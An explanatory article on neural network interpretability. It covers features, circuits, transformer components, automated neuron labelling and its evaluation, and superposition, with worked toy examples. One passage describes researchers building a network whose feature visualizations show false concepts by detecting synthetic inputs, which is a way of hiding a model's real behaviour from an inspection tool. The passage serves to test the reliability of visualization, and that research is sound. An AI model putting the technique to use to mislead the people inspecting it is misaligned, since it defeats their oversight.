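# Feature versus structure interpretability of deep neural networks

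## What a network's features are and what its structure is

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often millions or billions of them, that an automatic training process has adjusted until the program does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these numbers, but they explain very little on their own, so researchers who want to understand the network from the inside ask narrower questions. They study features by asking what the network's internal parts represent, for example whether some part of an image classifier responds to wheels. Studying structure means finding out how the connections between parts produce an output, such as how the classifier gets from wheels and windows to the answer "car".

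"Feature interpretability" and "structure interpretability" describe these two pursuits, but they are not a standard pair of technical terms. Many researchers who do either would call their work mechanistic interpretability.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

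a = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron (the activation space). A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along an axis.

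Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input, while its activations change with the input. A researcher who records activations therefore learns how the network responds to the inputs tested, whereas the weights govern its response to all inputs, including untested ones.

Without the bend in the ReLU, or some other nonlinear step, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum plus a constant. That cannot compute even exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. With such a sum, the output with both inputs off and the output with both on add up to the same total as the two outputs with a single input on, but for exclusive-or the first total is 0 and the second is 2.

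### One pair of features, three functions

Two neurons with a ReLU are enough to get around this. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let the hidden layer be

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The activation h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation h2 is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Three different output neurons could sit on top of this layer:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 (exclusive-or) | h1 − h2 (or) | h2 alone (and) |
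|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who studied only the hidden layer could describe both features perfectly and still not know which of the three functions the network computes, because that depends on the two output weights. The features do limit which functions are possible. Since h1 and h2 depend only on the sum x1 + x2, no choice of output weights could produce "x1 is on and x2 is off". The output a·h1 + b·h2 equals 0 with no input on, a with one on and 2a + b with both on, so a designer can still choose the last two values freely.

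A researcher can also know every weight in the exclusive-or network without knowing what x1 and x2 stand for. They could be wheels and windows in a photograph, or two switches that control the same staircase lamp. The weights are identical in both cases, and the researcher can predict every output without knowing what the inputs or outputs represent.

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) makes this point with a causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. In the diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. With these labels, the diagram looks completely transparent. Wentworth then replaces each label with a random string. This leaves every arrow and every calculation the diagram supports intact, but readers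 can no longer tell what it describes. The same arrows could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity.

Wentworth concluded that neural networks are no worse off than such diagrams, and that the network's lack of labels at least accurately reflects what people know. He also held that interpretability is exactly the work of connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. That seems too narrow, because a reader can still learn from a diagram labelled with random strings what would happen to one variable if another changed, which is real knowledge of how the system works. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that size matters too, because five unlabelled parameters are plainly easier to understand than 5,000, even if a trillion are hardly easier than a quadrillion.

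### Representation and processing, features and circuits

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) had already drawn a similar distinction between explanations of a deep network's representation and explanations of its processing. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, and they compared it to an account of a program's data structures. An explanation of processing shows why a particular input leads to a particular output, much as a trace of a program's execution would.

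Their "processing" differs somewhat from structure. It covers methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, and salience maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. LIME doesn't require looking at the network's weights. An explanation of processing in this sense also concerns one input at a time, whereas a network's structure is the same for every input.

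*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written at the AI company OpenAI, presented the version that shaped later work. It proposed studying networks as biologists study cells, neuron by neuron and connection by connection, and made three claims that it labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

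Here, a circuit is a piece of the network drawn as a graph. The nodes are neurons or directions, and the edges carry the weights between nodes in adjacent layers. For a direction u in one layer and a direction v in the next, the edge from u to v has strength v·(Wu), where W is the matrix of weights between the layers.

Most of Olah and colleagues' examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responds to cars, and its incoming weights let window detectors excite it from the top of its field of view and wheel detectors from the bottom. Other neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Earlier detectors for curves at a similar angle excite them, detectors for the opposite angle inhibit them, and the pattern of weights rotates with the angle a neuron detects. Olah and colleagues also used their understanding of a curve-detecting circuit to set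 all its weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

The dog-head circuit shows why a list of features would not have been enough. A neuron in a late layer responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its weights show that, over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and then combines them. The neuron could instead have responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and the label "dog head, any pose" would still have fit.

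In this programme, understanding a network's structure depends on knowing its features. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared a network's parameters (its weights and biases) to a compiled binary, a layer's activations to the program's state, and features to variables. Researchers don't have the source code. A reader can learn almost nothing from a weight between two unidentified neurons, but a weight between a dog-head detector and a detector for a dog head with a neck makes immediate sense.

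In 2020, it was unclear how far the approach extended beyond good examples. Olah and colleagues noted that they did not understand the role of the curve detectors' many smaller weights. They also described their evidence for the third claim, about similarity across networks, as anecdotal.

The word "circuit" is now used more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, defines a circuit as any subgraph of the network's computation whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour. Under this definition, a node can be a feature or a whole component, such as an entire layer. A circuit of whole components can show which parts matter for a behaviour without showing what any of them represents.

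### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" causes more trouble, partly because it is ambiguous. People use it for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment, and also for whatever inside the network represents that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing between the content of a representation and its vehicle, as philosophers of mind have long done. In the toy network above, the neuron h2 is the vehicle and "both inputs are on" is the content. Finding out which contents a network has learned to represent requires different evidence from finding out what form the vehicles take. A usable definition needs to include both content and vehicle: a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, carried by a neuron or a direction in activation space.

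That does not settle which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three possible definitions of a feature and found problems with each.

- A feature could be any function of the input at all. But then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", when it looks like a mixture of two.
- A feature could be a property that humans understand. But a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed yet, and it would be odd to deny that the pattern is a feature.
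- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. The authors worked with this definition while conceding that it is slightly circular. It is also awkward to apply, because the test concerns a larger network than the one at hand.

Olah favoured the idea that a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's own computation, but said he did not know how to define this properly.

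The view that features are directions is different because it describes how a network represents content, not which contents count as features. In its simplest version, a layer's activation vector is a sum, x1·d1 + x2·d2 + …, where each d is the fixed direction for one feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and affects behaviour related to that concept. Their definition allows concepts that have no natural human description, yet they also describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. They warn against assuming that a feature is the model's only representation of a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing requests,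 but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

Researchers apply the word "feature" to at least four kinds of object: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists these uses and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

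In the version of the toy network that computes "and", the output is h2 alone. Anyone can calculate exclusive-or from the hidden layer with perfect accuracy, as h1 − 2·h2, but the network never does, because the weight from h1 to the output is zero. Exclusive-or is therefore a feature of this network if a feature is any function of the input that someone can find in the activations, but not if a feature has to be a unit of the network's own computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this the difference between features of the activations and features of the model. The researchers suspect that methods which examine each layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations. The hidden activations of the "or", "and" and exclusive-or networks are identical, so in this case at least, only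 the output weights can show whether exclusive-or is a feature of the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current research concerns language models, and nearly all of these are transformers, an architecture with a few parts that InceptionV1 lacks. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. Each layer then has two stages, an attention stage and an MLP stage (for multilayer perceptron), and each stage adds its result to the vector it started from. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

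h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. Information that an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the end can respond to it directly. Multiplying the weights involved gives a virtual weight, which is the effective connection between parts of the network that are many layers apart.

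The attention stage moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and add their results separately. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, using three learned matrices. It compares the query at position t with the key at each position s up to and including t, and turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1:

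A(t, s) = softmax over s of (query_t · key_s / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions and passes the mixture through a fourth learned matrix before adding it to the residual stream at position t. The proportions A form the attention pattern. People often call them attention weights, but they are activations in the sense used above because they change with every input. Elhage and colleagues stress the clean separation between the query and key matrices, which determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices, which determine what information moves.

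The MLP stage works on each position separately and is made of ordinary neurons. One weight matrix maps the residual stream to a layer of neurons, each neuron applies a ReLU or a similar function, and a second matrix maps the results back to the residual stream. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

### Why both questions are hard

A network's features are unlabeled, and it is not obvious which parts of the network to label. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so the individual axes are not special. MLP neurons are better candidates because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces,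 cat legs and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions for different features.

There may also be no single correct list of features. The toy hidden layer can be described by "how many inputs are on" (h1) and "both are on" (h2). But h1 − h2 and h2 carry the same information, so "at least one is on" and "both are on" describe it equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the features researchers extract from real networks are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity either. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described the goal as carving networks at their joints. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to do this. Biologists study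 organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it helps with prediction, control or the researcher's other goals.

A network's structure is fully visible, but there is too much of it to follow. Gilpin and colleagues pointed out that listing all of a network's parameters and operations gives a complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, that list would include about 50 million parameters and some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. No one can follow an explanation that long, and shortening it risks leaving out something that matters. Neurons with several unrelated meanings make the structure even harder to interpret. When two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections,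 and its value alone doesn't distinguish them.

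## Describing what single neurons respond to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large dataset through the network, record the neuron's activation on every input, and look at the inputs with the highest activations. A person then has to work out what those inputs have in common.

In image networks, researchers usually treat a whole channel as one unit. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies each set of weights at every position in the image, and a channel is the resulting grid of activations. The grid records where a pattern occurs and how strongly.

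### Making an image instead of finding one

If all of a neuron's top photographs show dogs on grass, they can't settle whether it responds to the snout, the fur or the lawn. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, presented optimisation as a way to separate the cause of an activation from things that merely occur alongside it. The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In general form, it searches for

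x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ·R(x) ]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. What comes out is a synthetic picture.

Without the penalty, or some other constraint, the picture is mostly noise. Fine, high-frequency patterns that never occur in photographs can excite a neuron strongly, much as adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier) do. The usual remedies are called regularisation. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which also suppresses genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random between steps, so that only robust patterns survive. A third restricts the search to images that a separate generative model considers realistic. This produces the most lifelike pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the neuron and what came from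 the generative model.

Optimising an image to activate a neuron tends to find only one kind of image. For one neuron in *Feature Visualization*, the single optimised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the search had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

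### Matching units to labelled regions

With both methods, a person still has to name the pattern. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this step for image networks. It combined several datasets into one, called Broden, which labels objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel, and textures and scenes for whole images. The method takes a unit and these labelled images, and returns the best-matching concept with a score.

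For each unit, the method first finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region M where the activation is above the threshold. Finally, it compares M with the region L that carries a given label, adding up pixels over all the relevant images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

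This is the intersection over union. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 10,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 40,000, and the two overlap on 5,000. The union is 45,000 pixels, so the score is about 0.11 and the unit passes easily. If the overlap were only 2,000 pixels, the score would be 2,000/48,000, or about 0.042. The unit would still count as a lamp detector, although 80% of its active area lies outside the lamps.

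*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticised the method for such weak matches, and noted that only a small fraction of units in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, scored above 0.04. But the low scores are partly a product of the activation threshold. In the lamp example, even a unit that was active only on lamps could score no more than 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. The paper's other criticism, that an overlap doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise lamps, is harder to answer.

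In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues also rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer, which replaced its 256 units with random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a network adjusted to undo the rotation would give exactly the same outputs. At least in this network, nameable features were easier to find in single neurons than in arbitrary directions.

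### Having a language model write the label

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are already in its dataset. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) removed that limit by asking GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a smaller language model, GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five that produced the highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the neuron's activation next to each token and wrote a short description of the neuron.

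To score the description, they gave it to a simulator, which was also GPT-4, along with new text. The simulator predicted the neuron's activation on each token, as a whole number from 0 to 10, without seeing the real values. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

score = mean of (p − mean p)(a − mean a) / (σp · σa)

Here σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predicted and true activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a simulator that always predicted half the true activation would also score 1.

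As part of this work, OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran the procedure with GPT-3.5 as the simulator and got an average score of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons. They also tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts, which helped when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions but made no significant difference when GPT-4 did, so poor prompts were probably not the main cause of the low scores.

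*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated the same descriptions as literal claims that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. They also had little or no causal efficacy, meaning that intervening on the neuron did not affect the model's handling of the concept as the description implied. Bills and colleagues had checked their score against a more compute-intensive measure based on ablation and found the score a reasonable proxy for causal importance, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since a score can rank descriptions in roughly the right order even if most of them are bad.

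### How a plausible label misleads

Most of these methods start from a neuron's highest activations, which are a tiny part of its range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how much people learn from them. Participants saw 18 reference images for a unit, nine that activated it strongly and nine weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Across 767 units in nine image networks, they were right about 80% of the time when the references were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

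The new photographs in this test were those with the most extreme activations in the dataset. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test used slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activations, and fell almost to chance when the reference images were also synthetic. The activations tapered off smoothly with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the extreme images reflected a distinct mode of behaviour, which would have made the harder test unfair. People had learned to recognise the extreme cases but knew much less about the rest. The newer networks, with up to 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, were no easier to interpret.

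A neuron's label can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each of the 768 numbers in the final sentence representation of BERT, a Google language model, as a neuron. Among Quora questions, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they were descriptions of events that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone would have suggested a convincing label.

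To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

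Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the direction represents anything in the network. The result for random directions contrasts with the rotation experiment on AlexNet. One likely reason is that the BERT "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, and there is little reason to expect its individual axes to be special. The warning about datasets applies to any kind of neuron.

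### Can the pictures be trusted?

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a dataset of examples, but it has its own problem, which is that the optimised images differ greatly from the network's usual inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this to build a network whose visualizations are false. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and then wired up three more units:

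B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in real photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone who traced the inputs to A could detect the manipulation from the weights, but not from the visualization alone.

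Few people would deliberately manipulate their own network this way, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They visualized the output neurons for individual classes, fed the images back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, a class's visualization produced activations no more similar to those from photographs of that class than photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the later layers.

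They also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Someone who knows only where a function reaches its minimum and maximum, and its values there, can guess the midpoint of those values for any other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, because another network with the same two extremes can behave differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained neurons could be more predictable.

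Experiments with people suggest that visualizations carry some information. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants in a laboratory study chose which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing natural ones, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants did not do significantly better on units that experts had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones.

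That comparison may favour natural images, because the test images were natural too. Synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to activate, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Natural photographs and the other alternatives gave 66% to 67%, so synthetic images helped a little, but no more than simpler methods did.

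### Tests for a label

Many early evaluations showed people a neuron's top-activating examples and asked whether the label fitted them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains the problem with this using a neuron that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label (recall) | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron (precision) | IoU |
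|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking whether a label fits a neuron's top examples measures only recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Precision has the opposite weakness and gives "dog" a perfect score, even though that label misses other pets. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics with two checks. Randomly removing half of the correct concept's labels should lower a metric's score, and so should adding labels where they don't belong. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

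Bills and colleagues used simulation, which tests whether a label predicts a neuron's activation on each token. Simulation relies on correlation, but they calculated it on a mixture of top and random excerpts, a shortcut that fails the checks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead calculates the correlation for image neurons over an entire test set of 10,000 inputs.

Detection is a simpler task. A language model gets the label and a set of whole texts, and predicts which ones activate the neuron. A label that is too broad can easily pass this test if the texts that don't activate the neuron are chosen at random. Most random texts don't mention animals, so the label "animal" would pick out the texts that activate a neuron that responds to pets almost as well as "pet" would.

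Researchers can also test a label by writing new inputs that fit it and counting how many activate the neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does this with text from a language model, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) constructs new inputs for image neurons from a hypothesised concept. A label that fitted the original dataset only by coincidence should fail this test. But the test measures precision, so "dog" would pass as a label for the pet neuron even though it is too narrow.

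Researchers can also test a label by removing the labelled object from a photograph and leaving the rest unchanged. *LINE* (2026) did this with an image-editing model. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neuron with that label to nearly zero. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often labels pass the test. But they check whether a "dog" neuron is responding to dogs or to lawns in the same photographs more directly than a visualization does.

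### How well current labels do

Much of the recent evidence comes from labelling directions found by sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations using a learned dictionary of directions) rather than neurons. The labelling procedure is essentially the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash label and score about 250 of these features at a time in each of two language models. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, simulation scores averaged between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the collection of texts, and detection scores averaged between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The simulation scores are far above the 0.12 for random GPT-2 neurons, but the features, models and texts all differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress in labelling.

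The scores of individual features were much less reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new random sample from the same collection of texts, the share was about zero for simulation and at most 0.18 for detection. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the label mattered much less, with shares of 0.82 or more for both tests. One feature's score on one sample is therefore weak evidence of whether its label can be trusted, though an average over many features can be informative.

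Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that labels fail more systematically when the language changes. The study used public labels for features in Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, and selected features that activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If a label describes meaning, its feature should also activate on a Serbian translation. Features failed to activate on the translation up to four times as often as on an English rewording, a gap their labels do not indicate. Serbian has two alphabets, and failures were up to 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script, even though the words were identical. Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound because the features were selected using English and Russian sentences.

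*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports more encouraging results for neurons, though it gives no score. It examined neurons that help a model choose between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Many of the automatic descriptions and top examples concerned number, tense or agreement. One neuron had the English pronoun "it" among its strongest positive examples and various Russian nouns and pronouns among its negative ones. A label based only on the highest activations would have left out the Russian words. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons, but still scores the results by correlation, as Bills and colleagues did in 2023.

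Even a perfect label of this kind describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or might count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) therefore writes two descriptions for each group of neurons. The first describes the input tokens that activate the group, and the second describes the output tokens that the group makes more or less likely. To test the second description, a simulator uses it to predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly the neurons promote or suppress each possible continuation of a text.

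## Why one neuron can answer to several things

InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars is a problem for any labelling method. The label "cat" leaves out much of what activates it, and "cat or car" doesn't explain why it responds to both. Much of the field concluded from polysemantic neurons like this one that neurons were the wrong units to study. Whether that conclusion was right depends on how the mixtures arise. If a network packs unrelated features into one neuron to save space, a better label won't help. But cat faces and car fronts may also have something in common that people have overlooked.

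### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues proposed that the mixtures arise because a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer of n neurons can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore represent far more than n features, each with its own direction. Most of these directions can't lie along a neuron's axis, so each neuron responds to several features.

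Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others seem slightly active too. This interference matters least when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Few texts mention the Titanic or discuss broccoli, so directions for the two could overlap with little risk of both appearing at once. A nonlinear step such as a ReLU can also remove small false signals.

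To see whether training would produce such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction d_i for feature i, and b contains one bias per feature. For a single feature, the reconstruction is

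x′_i = ReLU( (d_i·d_i)·x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i·d_j)·x_j + b_i )

The term with x_i is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other features. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

In one experiment, the network had five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, training gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. This works because an active feature produces a negative value for its opposite, which the ReLU sets to zero. The pair fails only when both are active and cancel out. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, as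 the corners of a pentagon.

### The pentagon, worked through

Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart as seen from the centre. For unit vectors, the inner product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbouring features and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between non-neighbouring ones. We set every bias to −0.31.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five sums before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The bias lowers the two sums of 0.31 to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the output contains only feature 1, with a value of 0.69.

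| Active features | x′1 | x′2 | x′3 | x′4 | x′5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each reduces the other by 0.81, to 0.19, and the bias pushes both below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each and ends at 0.31 after the bias. The output therefore misses both features that are present and includes one that is absent. Neighbours such as features 1 and 2 instead raise each other. When both are active, the interference exactly cancels the bias, and both are recovered at full strength. Overlap can therefore help when the features that share space tend to occur together.

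Both hidden numbers in this network are polysemantic. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first hidden number is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4.

A short calculation shows how much sparsity matters. Suppose the five features are equally important, independent, and either 0 or 1. Instead of using the pentagon, a network could reproduce two features exactly and always output the average value of each of the other three.

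| How often each feature is active | Expected squared error, pentagon | Expected squared error, two features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.030 |

At 50%, several features are usually active at once and the pentagon's error is about twice as large, but at 1% its error is about a fifth as large.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that a toy network can compute the absolute value of its inputs while the features are in superposition. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, but wrote that it was very unclear which results would carry over from the toy model. They chose the toy model's features and knew how often each occurred, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features and their frequencies.

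### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of a neuron, whereas superposition is a property of a whole layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways to get polysemanticity without superposition. In the simplest, a rotation, two neurons represent two features along directions at 45° to their axes, so that the first feature raises both neurons' activations and the second raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. The other two ways are nonlinear representations of features and compositional representations that don't consist of separate features.

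Finding a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore not enough to establish superposition. The neuron may not even be polysemantic if a single property explains both responses.

### The case that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence. He had helped produce that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He presented the essay as a working hypothesis.

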